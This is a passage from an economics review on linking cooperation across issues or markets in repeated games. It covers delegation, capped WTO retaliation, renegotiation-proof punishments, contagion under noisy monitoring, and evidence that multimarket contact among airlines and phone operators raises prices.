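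The two models still cover different situations. In Spagnolo's model, each issue produces a separate payoff, and the issues are connected only through how the government values those payoffs together. In Limão's model, a tariff directly changes production and therefore pollution, so the environmental payoff itself depends on the tariff.

When payoffs are complementary, doing well on one issue makes the other matter more, so cheating on both becomes especially profitable. According to the 2001 version of Spagnolo's paper, linkage does not reduce enforcement in this case, because a government can cheat on both issues at once whether or not an agreement links them, and the parties have to deter joint cheating either way. This corrects the abstract of an earlier version, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, which suggests that linkage does reduce enforcement.

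Spagnolo's remedy is to give the issues to separate agencies, for example by leaving monetary policy to an independent central bank. Each agency has the same aims as the government but controls only one issue, so no agency can cheat on both at once. To see how much this can help, suppose a government's utility in the same two games is the product of its payoffs. Cooperating in both gives 3 × 3 = 9, cheating in one gives 5 × 3 = 15, and cheating in both gives 5 × 5 = 25. During punishment, utility is 3 if one agreement has failed and 1 if both have.

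- If the government controls both issues, it can cheat on both, so the critical discount factor is (25 − 9)/(25 − 1), or 0.67, with or without linkage.
- If separate agencies control them and the agreements are not linked, it is (15 − 9)/(15 − 3), or 0.50.
- If separate agencies control them and the agreements are linked, it is (15 − 9)/(15 − 1), or 0.43.

Delegation reduces the gain from cheating, and linkage increases the punishment, so they work best together. But if a linked agreement required one office to control both issues, the governments would need a δ of 0.67 rather than the 0.50 needed with separate agencies. Spagnolo finds that linkage can reduce cooperation when it rules out delegation and the issues have similar amounts of slack, which leaves little to gain from reallocating it.

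All of this depends on the agencies being independent, because a government that can overrule them can still cheat on both issues at once. In Spagnolo's model, agencies are independent enough if the law requires parliament to debate and approve any change to their mandate or leadership.

### When the rules cap retaliation

The models so far allow retaliation on every linked issue at full strength. World Trade Organization rules are more restrictive. Chisik and Onder (2017), in *Does Limited Punishment Limit the Scope for Cross-Retaliation?*, consider two of them. One limits retaliation to the harm the breach caused. Under the other, the injured country should retaliate in the same sector if it can, and may turn to another sector or agreement only if same-sector retaliation would not be "practical or effective". Critics say the second rule disadvantages developing countries, which often import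 too little for their tariffs to hurt a rich country.

Chisik and Onder show that restricting retaliation in other sectors can strengthen enforcement when total retaliation is capped. Under a cap, retaliation in another sector replaces retaliation in the original sector instead of adding to it, so the cheater can continue undisturbed in the original sector.

*Limiting Cross-Retaliation when Punishment is Limited* (2010), an earlier version of their paper, gives an example in which two countries trade in two identical, independent sectors. Each country earns 10 per sector when both keep tariffs low. If one raises its tariff moderately in a sector while the other's stays low, the first earns 16 there and the second earns 1. If both raise tariffs moderately, each earns 4. A country that raises its tariff steeply while its partner's stays low earns 19, but if both do so, each earns 0. Under full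 cooperation, each country therefore earns 20 per period across the two sectors.

| Response to a breach | Cheat's payoff at first | Cheat's payoff in later periods | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, in both sectors | 19 + 19 = 38 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Capped, in the same sector | 16 + 10 = 26 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 0.50 |
| Capped, in the other sector | 16 + 10 = 26 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 0.67 |

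Retaliation in the same sector reduces the cheat's payoff there from 16 to 4, a loss of 12 per period, while retaliation in the other sector reduces its payoff there from 10 to 1, a loss of 9. The second loss is smaller because a country gains less from a high tariff when its partner's tariff is also high. The same pattern appears in two copies of the fishing agreement. If one neighbour overfishes and the other may respond only by overfishing in the other sea, the critical discount factor rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

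After a breach, though, both countries prefer retaliation in the other sector, because each then earns 17 per period instead of 14. They would agree to this weaker punishment, and a country tempted to cheat can foresee that. For any δ from 0.50 up to 0.67, cooperation therefore holds only if the countries commit in advance to retaliating in the same sector.

The example assumes that the cheating country keeps its higher tariff while its partner retaliates. Trade disputes can last long enough for this to matter. In a dispute over the European Community's banana rules, the United States received authority for retaliation worth $191.4 million a year from April 1999, and both sides kept their measures until July 2001.

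The milder punishment has the advantage that it can limit the breach if cooperation fails anyway. Suppose a government's δ unexpectedly drops to 0.45, too low for any of the three punishments to deter it. It would choose a moderate breach in one sector over steep tariffs in both if it faced capped retaliation in the other sector, but it would choose the steep tariffs if the capped retaliation came in the same sector.

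Chisik and Onder's result is a good reason to start with retaliation in the same sector, provided the injured country can do real damage there. A small country may be unable to do that to a much larger one. Ecuador won permission to retaliate under other agreements against the European Community over bananas, as did Antigua and Barbuda against the United States over internet gambling, and Brazil against the United States over cotton. Chisik and Onder count nine such requests, of which only these three were authorised.

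## Who would choose to link, and would they carry out the threat?

Most of the calculations so far assume that an injured party carries out its threat. Chisik and Onder's model gives a reason to doubt this, because after a breach both trading countries would rather switch to a punishment that hurts them less.

The fishing neighbours face the same temptation. Suppose one of them overfishes while the two agreements are linked. Under the grim trigger, the other would end both agreements, reducing each country's payoff from 8 units per period to 3. If the cheat proposed that they forget the matter, the victim would gain 5 units per period by agreeing, compared with only 2 if the agreements were separate. Linkage makes the threatened punishment larger, but it also gives the victim more reason not to carry it out, so the threat does little to deter a country that expects to be forgiven.

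### A punishment the victim wants to carry out

Game theorists usually call a threat credible if neither player, acting alone, would want to back out of it. The grim trigger is credible in this sense, because a player who cooperates while the other defects forever does worse than by defecting too. But Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that the players could back out together. They doubt that players who can talk after a breach would carry out a punishment that hurts them both, or that the threat of it would deter them.

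Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stricter test. They define an agreement to include instructions for what to do after every possible breach. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if those instructions never put the players in a position where both would do better by moving to another point in the same agreement. The grim trigger fails this test because, after a breach, both players would do better by returning to the start of the agreement.

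Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation, contrary to Farrell's initial claim. He did so by designing punishments that always benefit the punisher. The cheat cooperates for a time while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. The victim has no reason to forgive early, because defecting against a cooperator brings the highest payoff in the game. In the neighbours' case, a country that overfished would spend the next season respecting its quota and keeping its tariffs low, while the other fished freely and taxed the cheat's goods. The victim would receive 12 units that season instead of 8.

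The cheat has to accept this, though nobody can force it to. Suppose the penance lasts one round, and a cheat that refuses it by defecting still owes it in the next round. Two conditions must then hold:

- Cheating doesn't pay: T − R ≤ δ(R − S)
- Refusing the penance doesn't pay: P − S ≤ δ(R − S)

In both of Montez and colleagues' laboratory games, R is 135, P is 60 and S is 45. T is 216 in the hard game and 144 in the easy one.

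| | Hard game | Easy game | Both, linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating, T − R | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Gain from refusing penance, P − S | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Loss one round later, R − S | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Critical δ with one round of penance | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Critical δ with the grim trigger | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.375 |

In the easy game, a δ of 0.10 would be enough to deter cheating, but a player that impatient would refuse the penance after cheating. The threshold is therefore the δ needed to accept the penance, which is 15/90, or about 0.17. In the hard game and the linked pair, the threshold is the δ needed to deter cheating.

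Linkage lowers the threshold for cooperation in the hard game by about 0.14 under the grim trigger and by 0.40 with one round of penance. Linkage can therefore matter more when punishments must be mild, because parties that can't make a punishment last longer can still make it harsher by extending it to another issue. The risk to the easy game also grows. For any δ between 0.17 and 0.50, players who link the games lose cooperation they could have kept in the easy one.

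Much of this depends on the penance being short. With a penance of two rounds, the hard game needs a δ of about 0.57 and the linked pair about 0.41, so linkage helps only slightly more than it does under the grim trigger. According to Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), punishments in the prisoner's dilemma can be renegotiation-proof without raising the threshold. If the players can adjust the length of the penance finely enough, the harshest one a cheat will accept leaves it exactly as well off as permanent mutual defection would, and so deters just as well. Spagnolo likewise remarks that little would change in his model of linked policy issues if governments used van Damme's punishments instead of the grim trigger.

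Some evidence suggests that people punish in this milder way. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which chance sometimes altered the players' intended moves. Earlier work had found that many subjects played variants of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. Most of that evidence fits "Payback", a similar strategy that can be sustained in equilibrium, unlike tit-for-tat. The experiment used a single game, so it can't show whether people would extend such a punishment to a second game.

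Penance works less well outside the prisoner's dilemma. When firms compete by undercutting each other's prices, the punisher must earn something during the punishment; otherwise it would rather forgive the cheat. But the cheat can undercut any fixed price at which the punisher earns a profit. Farrell and Maskin find that the punisher has to keep its price unpredictable, and that even very patient firms can then share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least nearly a third of it. In their variant of rock-paper-scissors, no cooperation survives renegotiation.

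Cash payments between the players would also complicate matters. A round of penance in the easy game lowers the cheat's payoff by 90 and raises the victim's by only 9, so both would gain if the cheat paid the victim, say, 20 to call it off. Deterrence would then depend on how hard the victim bargained.

### Tariffs and joint research

Some real sanctions benefit the country that imposes them. In the trade model in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019), a country does best when it taxes its partner's goods and the partner does not respond. A tariff can therefore serve as penance, but only if the target does not retaliate. If it does, both countries end up worse off than under free trade, and the punisher would have done better to forgive. Barrett and Dannenberg think a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because retaliating is the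 target's best response. Under van Damme's scheme, the target would hold back only because retaliation would prolong the punishment.

When two countries end a joint research programme, by contrast, each loses access to the other's results. With more than two members, the effect on the punishers depends on the size of the group. Carraro and Marchiori assume that each member's benefit from joint research first rises with membership and then falls. New members make the research more productive, but they are also commercial rivals, and cheaper production gives a smaller advantage when more rivals share it. A large research club might therefore gain by expelling a cheat, while a small one would hurt itself, so the threat of expulsion is more believable from the large club.

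### Voting on whether to link

Even if everyone believes the threat, the parties still have to want the link. In Carraro and Marchiori's model, identical countries vote before negotiations begin on whether to link a public good, such as a stable climate, to joint research. They then decide which agreements to sign, and finally set their policies. Linkage requires a unanimous vote because it is a negotiating rule that would bind everyone. A country votes for it only if the worst payoff it could get with linkage exceeds the best it could get without it.

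This example uses invented payoffs for ten countries. If the issues are separate, three countries sign the climate agreement and all ten join the research agreement. A country that joins only the research agreement gets 6 from the climate and 8 from research, a total of 14, and no country gets more. If the issues are linked, seven countries sign, and each gets 10 from the climate and 7 from research, a total of 17. Carraro and Marchiori think that countries outside the linked agreement usually do even better than its members. In that case, every country gets at least 17 with linkage and at most 14 without it, so all ten vote to link.

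Linkage would win the vote because a climate free-rider would gain 4 by joining the larger climate coalition and lose 1 because the research group is smaller. If the larger coalition gave its members only 6.5 from the climate, the total would be 13.5 and the countries would reject linkage, although it would more than double the number protecting the climate. The number of signatories can therefore be a misleading measure of whether linkage is worthwhile. The voting rule is very strict, however, and Carraro and Marchiori note that a majority vote would make linkage easier to adopt.

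Barrett and Dannenberg put a similar choice to students at two German universities. The students played in groups of five with red and black playing cards, and the instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. Handing in a red card contributed to a public good and gave 2 tokens to every player, including the contributor. A black card gave 5 tokens only to its owner. Each player also earned tokens from trade with the other four, 3 per partner in some groups and 1 per partner in others.

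In the unlinked game, everyone received the full gains from trade whatever cards they played, so a player always earned more by playing a black card. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors lost the gains from trading with each other. When the gains from trade were large, a player earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four did. When the gains were small, all four others had to contribute. The linked game thus had two equilibria, one in which everyone contributed and one in which nobody did.

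Barrett and Dannenberg show that when outsiders can retaliate, the second equilibrium is always the safer choice for a player who thinks the others are as likely to contribute as not. Groups in which some players contributed and others didn't did worst. If two players contribute and three don't, with large gains from trade, the average payoff is 19 tokens in the unlinked game and 11.8 in the linked one.

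Each group played five rounds with the games unlinked, then voted four times on whether to link them, playing five more rounds after each vote. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote was enough to link the games for everyone. Under the multilateral rule, linking took three of the five votes when the gains from trade were large and four when they were small, and those who had voted for it had to contribute. Twenty groups played each version.

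| Gains from trade and voting rule | Groups linking after first vote | Groups linking after last vote | Contributions in linked groups, last five rounds | Average payoff in linked groups, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 of 22 |
| Large, multilateral | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 of 22 |
| Small, unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 of 14 |
| Small, multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 of 14 |

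Contributions were 40 to 46 per cent in the opening unlinked rounds. In groups that stayed unlinked, they had fallen to 17 to 36 per cent by the last five rounds. Part of the difference may come from which groups chose to link, since more cooperative groups may have been more willing to do so.

The comparison between voting rules is cleaner because it includes every group under each rule. The multilateral rule gave higher average payoffs when the gains from trade were small, but not significantly different ones when the gains were large. It also protected the worst-off groups. Under the unilateral rule, groups that linked and failed to coordinate either failed again or gave up on linkage in 15 of 18 cases.

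Majority voting alone did not produce this advantage. In a third version, a majority could link the games but its members remained free to play either card, and these groups did no better than under the unilateral rule. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2022) concludes that success requires a majority to both agree and commit to linking.

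In theory, nobody could lose by voting to link under the multilateral rule, since the obligation to contribute took effect only if enough others accepted it. Many subjects still voted against linking at first. In a questionnaire afterwards, players in groups that never linked tended to expect others to behave the same way in both games, so they may not have seen what linkage would change.

The experiment provides more evidence about choosing linkage than about carrying out the threat. The loss of trade followed automatically from the cards, so no subject had to decide whether to accept a loss in order to punish a free-rider. A real government would have to make that decision, and people at home would have views on it.

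### Pressure from domestic groups

A government's own supporters may stop it from forgiving a foreign breach, even when it would rather do so. Lohmann (1997) finds in *Linkage Politics* that when domestic and international punishments are linked, strong incentives at home can make up for weak ones abroad. For example, a government might promise its steelmakers that it will answer foreign breaches with tariffs. It would then lose their support if it backed down, which makes the threat more believable to the foreign government.

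Domestic politics can also undermine a threat. Exporters who depend on the other country's market will press their government not to disrupt it, and a foreign government that knows this may expect its violations to be forgiven. Lohmann also finds that, under some conditions, governments do better to keep domestic and international issues separate.

Linkage can change which groups lobby on an issue. Farmers who benefit from protection have strong reasons to lobby against cheaper imports, while manufacturers have little reason to care about farm policy. But if a deal on industrial goods depends on agricultural reform, manufacturers have something to lose if farmers block the reform. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, tested this argument on American negotiations with Japan and the EU from 1970 to 1999. Agricultural liberalisation was more likely in both places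 when an institution tied agricultural issues to industrial ones. Davis argues that the institution makes the linkage credible, and her case studies trace how linkage changed the lobbying.

Discussing both subjects in the same round of talks is not enough to link them. According to *Agricultural Trade*, Schoppa's review of Davis's book, governments in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s made great progress on tariffs for manufactured goods but treated agriculture as a side issue. Europe refused to change its Common Agricultural Policy, and Japan kept quotas on goods including rice, oranges and canned pineapples. Manufacturers could get their tariff cuts without farm reform, so they had no reason to oppose the farmers.

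Davis's evidence is mainly about negotiation linkage, which is linkage used to get governments to sign. But a manufacturer who lobbied for farm reform to win access to a foreign market has the same reason to oppose a later breach that would put that access at risk.

Ordinary citizens may favour linked punishments too. Tingley and Tomz studied opinion on climate change in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for making limits on fossil fuel use conditional on other countries doing the same, but significant support for economic sanctions against polluters, especially those violating a treaty. A government that imposed such sanctions might therefore meet less public resistance than one that retaliated by polluting more. But survey respondents can endorse sanctions without bearing their effects, and support could fall once prices rose.

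## How does a failure in one domain spread to another?

Linkage can end the fishing neighbours' tariff agreement even when each sees everything the other does, if they are too impatient to sustain the linked pair of agreements. Usually they can't see everything. If the nets come up half empty, one fleet may have exceeded its quota, or fish may have been scarce that year for natural reasons. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, where each party observes a signal that depends partly on the other's conduct and partly on luck. Under linkage, a mistaken belief that a neighbour overfished can end low tariffs as well. In *The risk of contagion from multimarket contact*, Thomas and Willig (2006) call this danger among firms contagion.

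### Why the parties must punish bad luck

Thomas adds noise to the earlier case of two firms that sell the same product. Neither firm can now see the other's prices, and in each period no customers come with probability α. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether the market was empty or its rival undercut it.

If the collusion works, neither firm ever undercuts, so every period without sales is bad luck and both firms know it. They must start a price war anyway, because if they always forgave a period without sales, a firm could undercut every time and blame the market.

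This makes punishment expensive. With the monopoly profit again set at 1, each firm earns ½ in a normal period and could gain another ½ by undercutting. To deter that, a period without sales has to reduce each firm's future profits by a present value of ½. But firms that never cheat pay the same ½ whenever the market is empty, so their average payoff per period is

½(1 − α) − ½α = ½(1 − 2α).

Half of the loss from noise comes from missing customers and half from the punishment. Noise also raises the critical discount factor, because collusion now requires (1 − α)δ ≥ ½, where α is the chance that the market is empty. If that chance is one in four, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Under perfect monitoring, firms never have to carry out a threat that works, but here they do so repeatedly even though neither has cheated.

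### One bad signal, two lost agreements

Thomas illustrates contagion with two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a bad shock. The firms use the grim trigger, either in each market separately or in both markets as soon as one goes wrong. After one period, the chances are:

| | Cooperation in both | In one | In neither | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 | 1.5 |
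| Linked | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 | 1.125 |

Linking the markets doesn't change the chance of bad luck, so the firms are just as likely to keep cooperating in both. But when cooperation would have survived in only one market, they now lose it there too. These losses build up over time, and after four periods the expected number of cooperating markets is 0.63 if they are separate and 0.20 if they are linked.

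To make up for the first period's loss, cooperation in each surviving market would have to be worth a third more than before, since 1.5/1.125 = 4/3. Alternatively, linkage could sustain cooperation in a market that would otherwise have none. If only one of the two markets could sustain cooperation on its own, linkage would raise cooperation from 0.75 markets to 1.125 and would be worth its risks, at least for that period.

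The fishing neighbours are in this second position. Suppose both can see tariffs perfectly, but the catch wrongly suggests overfishing in one season out of four. Real overfishing always shows up in the catch. The quota on its own would then need a δ of 0.80 instead of 0.60, and the linked pair would need about 0.59 instead of 0.44. So at δ = 0.75, the neighbours can enforce the quota only by linking it to tariffs.

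With a discount factor of δ = 0.75, the governments would do better not to link the agreements. Compared with having no agreements, the tariff agreement alone is worth 3 per period for ever, or 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12. The linked pair is worth 5 per period but survives each period with a probability of only 0.75, so it is worth 5/(1 − 0.75 × 0.75) = 11.4. At δ = 0.65, linking is better, with the pair worth 9.8 and tariffs alone 8.6. Tariffs alone become the better choice above about δ = 0.73, because more patient governments put more weight on eventually losing their low tariffs. Under perfect monitoring, neighbours who could enforce the linked pair but not the quota alone always gained by linking, but they may not gain when there are false alarms.

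### When noise makes linkage useless, harmful or helpful

Thomas acknowledges that permanent punishment in every market is crude, so he also looks for the best symmetric arrangement the firms could sustain with any pattern of punishments. The results are less one-sided.

Linkage doesn't help if one market has no noise and the noisy one can already sustain some collusion. Firms can use the slack in the noiseless market to punish an empty period in the noisy one, but this doesn't reduce their losses. An empty period must still cost each firm ½, whichever market the price war takes place in, and empty periods are as frequent as before.

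Linkage is also useless if both markets can sustain some collusion and both have very little noise. The firms would like to punish only when both markets are empty. But a firm could then undercut in one market, count on normal demand in the other, and escape punishment while "professing its innocence". To deter this, the rare punishment would have to cost the firm more than all its future profits.

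Linking markets can harm the firms if the noisy market is too noisy to sustain collusion by itself. With a discount factor of δ = 0.75, collusion in a market without noise is worth 2 to each firm. Linking it to a second market that is empty 40 per cent of the time raises the total to 2.4. If the second market is empty 60 per cent of the time, the firms can still enforce collusion in both, but the total drops to 1.6. The second market contributes ½(1 − 2α) per period, where α is the probability that it is empty. This contribution is negative once α exceeds ½, because the price wars set off by the second market then cost the firms more than they earn from colluding there.

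The helpful case is the strangest. Thomas takes a noisy market that is empty 40 per cent of the time and a calm one that is empty 10 per cent of the time, again with δ = 0.75. Separately, the noisy market sustains no collusion and the calm one is worth 1.6. Linked, they are worth 2.2. His formulas give these values for a firm's future profits after each outcome:

| Empty market | Separate | Linked |
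|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| Noisy only | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Calm only | 0.93 | 2.20 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The firms forgive an empty calm market unless the noisy market is also empty. A firm that undercuts in the calm market gains ½, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the noisy market will be empty by chance in the same period, in which case the firm's future profits drop from 1.70 to 0.03. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.75 × 1.67, or about ½, which is just enough to deter undercutting.

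If the noisy market were empty only 20 per cent of the time, linking would add nothing, but the firms would earn 2.8 without it. They would prefer this to a noisier market in which linking helps.

### Why more domains can mean better evidence

The audit works because the firms judge two signals together. The same idea improves the earlier example, with two markets that are each empty a quarter of the time. If δ is 0.9 and the firms punish only when both markets are empty, they punish wrongly in one period out of 16. In Thomas's model, their total profits then have these present values:

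| Response | Separate | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent price war after any empty market | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Mildest price wars that deter cheating | 5.0 | 6.25 |

So linkage hurts the firms under the harsh response and helps them under the mild one. The firms would earn 7.5 if they never had to punish. Under the mild response, linking the markets halves the cost of punishment from 2.5 to 1.25, the same as punishment in a single market would cost.

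Kobayashi and Ohta (2012), in *Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact*, find the same pattern for any number of markets when both firms see the same signals. In the best symmetric arrangement, the total loss equals the loss from the single market with the strongest temptation. Spreading that total over more markets reduces the loss in each.

Punishing only when every market is empty gives hardly any protection against a firm that cheats in just one. The punishment must therefore be large, and less patient firms may place too little value on the future for it to work. With four markets like those above and δ = 0.9, the punishment would have to take away 35.6 from a firm whose entire future is worth about 13.8. These firms would need to punish after fewer bad signals, and so would punish by mistake more often.

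Matsushima (2001), in *Multimarket contact, imperfect monitoring, and implicit collusion*, proves that firms that meet in very many markets can come close to full cooperation at almost the same δ as under perfect monitoring. They can't do this in one market. Signals from many markets are more informative together because chance variation averages out. Suppose each of 100 markets is empty a quarter of the time when both firms are honest. A firm will then see about 25 empty markets in a typical period, and more than 40 less than once in a thousand periods. If its rival undercuts it in half of the markets, it will see about 62.

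Gertner and McCutcheon also reached an optimistic result in an unpublished 1994 paper. According to Thomas, they found that linking identical markets always helps when demand shocks are hidden and independent. Thomas himself finds no gain when the noise is slight, but they used a different punishment scheme and the results are hard to compare directly.

Linking markets can also even out the temptation to cheat. In Sekiguchi (2015), *Multimarket contact under demand fluctuations*, firms see each other's prices and know the current demand, but undercutting is more tempting in a boom. Suppose a firm's share of the full collusive profit is equally likely to be 1 or 2, undercutting doubles it, and δ is 0.55. In a single market, firms must settle for less during booms, so they average 1.29 instead of 1.50, a shortfall of 0.21. With two linked markets, the combined shortfall is only 0.12 because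 booms often don't coincide. Sekiguchi proves that the combined shortfall disappears as the number of markets grows, provided the firms are patient enough to sustain more than minimal collusion. However, firms in this model can't mistake bad luck for cheating, so the result doesn't address the risk of false alarms.

The optimists and the pessimists differ mostly in what they assume about the signals. Matsushima's result requires many markets, while Thomas's model has two. Whether the signals are independent matters as much as how many there are. If a recession empties both of Thomas's one-in-four markets together, a firm can undercut in both and the result will look exactly like a recession. Two signals are then no better than one, and linked firms earn 5.0, the same as separate firms.

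The parties also need to agree on what they have seen. Thomas's firms both know when one of them has sold nothing. If each party has only its own private signal, one may punish a suspected breach when the other doesn't know it is under suspicion, and the punishment then looks like a breach. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, designed a linked strategy for this case. With two markets it never did better than a forgiving version of tit-for-tat played separately in each, but with six markets and δ = 0.7 it did better by 0.9 to 4.8 per cent. Chan and Zhang (2019), in *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking*, consider judging conduct over many periods together, where the unavoidable loss also depends on what becomes self-evident to everyone.

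Governments seem closer to the pessimistic case because they tend to link a few issues rather than a hundred, and a diplomatic quarrel can make conduct on all of them look worse in the same year.

### Limiting the spread

Waiting for several bad signals has the most direct support of the safeguards, because it turned a harmful link into a helpful one in the one-in-four example. The signals need to come from separate sources. For the neighbours, a poor catch together with satellite images of boats in closed waters would be much stronger evidence than two measurements of the same poor catch.

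Limiting how long a punishment lasts helps even within a single agreement. In one of Thomas's one-in-four markets, with δ = 0.9, collusion is worth 1.15 to each firm if an empty period starts a permanent price war and 2.33 if it starts a three-period one. A two-period price war would be too short to deter cheating. With several markets, the parties also have to decide how the punishments interact. Thomas asks, for instance, whether a punishment under way in one market should restart after a defection in another. If a linked treaty doesn't settle this, the parties could end up in a second dispute about how to end the first.

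The same reasoning favors proportionate punishment, because any punishment beyond what deters cheating only hurts parties who never cheated. In Iwasaki and colleagues' 2016 strategy, firms divide their markets into two groups and punish only in the second. Each bad signal from the second group usually raises the probability of punishment by a small, fixed amount. The probability jumps only if every signal from the first group is bad. Cooperation in the first group always continues, so a false alarm never ends cooperation in every market.

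Investigating before retaliating reduces false alarms, and it may remove the reason for linking. Suppose the neighbours set up a joint inquiry that lowers the rate of false alarms about fishing from one season in four to one in ten, without ever clearing a neighbour that cheated. At δ = 0.75, the linked agreements are then worth 15.4, compared with 12 from tariffs alone. But the quota can now also be enforced without linkage, and the two separate agreements are worth 18.2. An inquiry takes time, though, and in Fearon's model a longer delay before the response makes cheating more attractive, so the neighbours would have to stop disputed fishing during the inquiry.

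An earlier study supports exempting one area of cooperation from any punishment. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2015), in *How Is Cooperation/Collusion Sustained in Repeated Multimarket Contact with Observation Errors?*, searched all 4,096 two-market strategies that switch a firm between at most two modes of behaviour. Over a fairly wide range of noise, the best equilibrium they found was one they call "locally cautioning". A firm cooperates in both markets until it sees bad signals from both, and then defects in only one. It resumes full cooperation as soon as it sees a good signal from the market where it kept cooperating.

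In one comparison, firms would have earned 1 per market per period under full cooperation. They earned 0.96 by locally cautioning, 0.92 by punishing in both markets, and 0.74 by treating the markets separately with one-period punishments. The firms can show goodwill in the protected market while they are punishing each other, so they usually recover after one period.

By analogy, the neighbours could keep a hotline between their coastguards, and perhaps the exchange of catch data, outside the link. Cutting these off would add little to the punishment and would make it harder to discover that nobody had overfished. However, the strategy works only in a narrow range of conditions. The gain from cheating in the study was only 0.12, so a brief punishment in one market could offset it. With perfect monitoring the strategy fails, because a firm that cheats in one market produces only one bad signal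 and goes unpunished.

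## Do people and firms that meet in several domains cooperate more?

Two large airlines may compete on hundreds of routes, so an airline that undercuts a rival on one route has a lot to lose on the others. Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, studied fares on the 1,000 largest domestic routes in the United States. They found that fares were higher on routes where the carriers also met on many other routes. The title refers to industry experts' claim that airlines follow a golden rule, each treating a rival on the rival's routes as it would like to be treated on its own.

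### Airlines and mobile phones

Ciliberto and Williams, in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, repeated the analysis with data on 17 carriers from 2006 to 2008. Both studies give each route a contact score, which is the number of routes that two carriers both serve, averaged over every pair of carriers on the route. If three airlines fly a route and the pairs meet on 800, 300 and 100 routes, the score is 400. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of contact raised fares by about 5 per cent in the original estimates and by 3 per cent in the repeat.

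The estimate depends on choices that have little to do with collusion. When Ciliberto and Williams included all 6,366 routes in their data, routes with more contact had lower fares. A route with only one airline has no pairs of airlines, so its contact score is zero, and monopolists charge high fares. When they excluded the monopoly routes, the effect was positive again, but the same increase in contact now raised fares by less than 1 per cent.

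None of these comparisons shows that contact causes high fares, because airlines choose where to fly. Suppose a city attracts many business travellers, who pay more. The big national carriers, which already meet all over the country, will all want to serve it. Its routes will then have high fares and high contact scores even if no airline holds back for fear of retaliation. Evans and Kessides partly addressed this problem by comparing each route with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed feature of the route. But a local boom could still raise fares and draw in new carriers at the same time.

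Ciliberto and Williams therefore used leases on airport gates, because these affect which airlines serve a route but don't respond to current fares. An airline needs gates to fly from an airport, and most leases last more than ten years. American Airlines, for example, tried to give up its gates at Dallas Love Field, but the airport refused and the airline had to pay until the lease ran out in 2011. Using only the differences in contact that gate leases predict, Ciliberto and Williams found that the same increase in contact raised fares by 6.5 per cent, or by 8.5 per cent when they excluded monopoly routes.

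This method works only if gates affect fares through contact alone. An airline that holds most of the gates at an airport may charge more there because newcomers can't get in. Ciliberto and Williams control for hubs and for the size of each carrier's network at the airport, which should remove some but perhaps not all of this effect.

They also looked for two other signs of collusion. Colluding airlines should set fares closer together. They should also change their fares less, because a rival can't easily tell whether a fare cut reflects lower costs or cheating. When a pair of carriers had 10 per cent more contact, the gap between their fares was about 1 per cent smaller and their fares varied about 1 per cent less over time. The differences between pairs can be much larger, since some meet on thirty times as many routes as others.

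Ciliberto and Williams estimated how far each pair of airlines coordinated their fares. In the second quarter of 2007, Delta and Alaska Airlines met on 35 routes and did not cooperate, while Delta and US Airways met on 1,150 routes and coordinated almost perfectly. Extra contact increased coordination only between pairs that had little or moderate contact to begin with.

These estimates depend on inferred costs. If we assume that the airlines were competing, the same fares imply marginal costs 40 per cent higher. The fares could therefore reflect higher costs instead of collusion, and the evidence against that explanation has to come from the model of demand and the gate data.

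Mobile telephony has an advantage as a test because American regulators licensed only two cellular operators in each area, so high local prices could not attract a third. Parker and Roller (1997) used these markets in *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies* to test how competitive a duopoly is. But cross-ownership between operators gave them a separate reason to compete less.

Busse (2000), in *Multimarket Contact and Price Coordination in the Cellular Telephone Industry*, identified a pricing pattern that seems to have let operators coordinate across markets, and estimated that it raised prices by about 7 to 10 per cent. This estimate measures the effect of the pricing pattern, not of contact by itself. Two operators that met in many markets without using the pattern would need some other way to make clear that they were treating those markets as linked.

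Most studies of firms find higher prices where firms have more contact across markets, according to Eizenberg and colleagues. But counting shared markets is a rough test of the theory, because identical markets add no enforcement and a contact score doesn't show where firms have slack. Eizenberg and colleagues estimated the slack in Israeli food markets and found a small potential effect that was much the same in all 43 months of their data. The airline results may fit better with models of imperfect monitoring, in which firms that meet in very many markets can detect cheating more reliably.

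### Simulations in which linkage helps

Computer simulations let researchers switch linkage on and off, which they can't do with airlines. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) simulates a population of 50 players who meet in pairs and play two repeated games with each partner. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5 in one game and 3 in the other. A player's strategy sets the probability of cooperating in each game, based on what the partner did last time. Without linkage, players respond in each game only to the partner's last move in that game, while with linkage they can respond to the partner's last moves in both.

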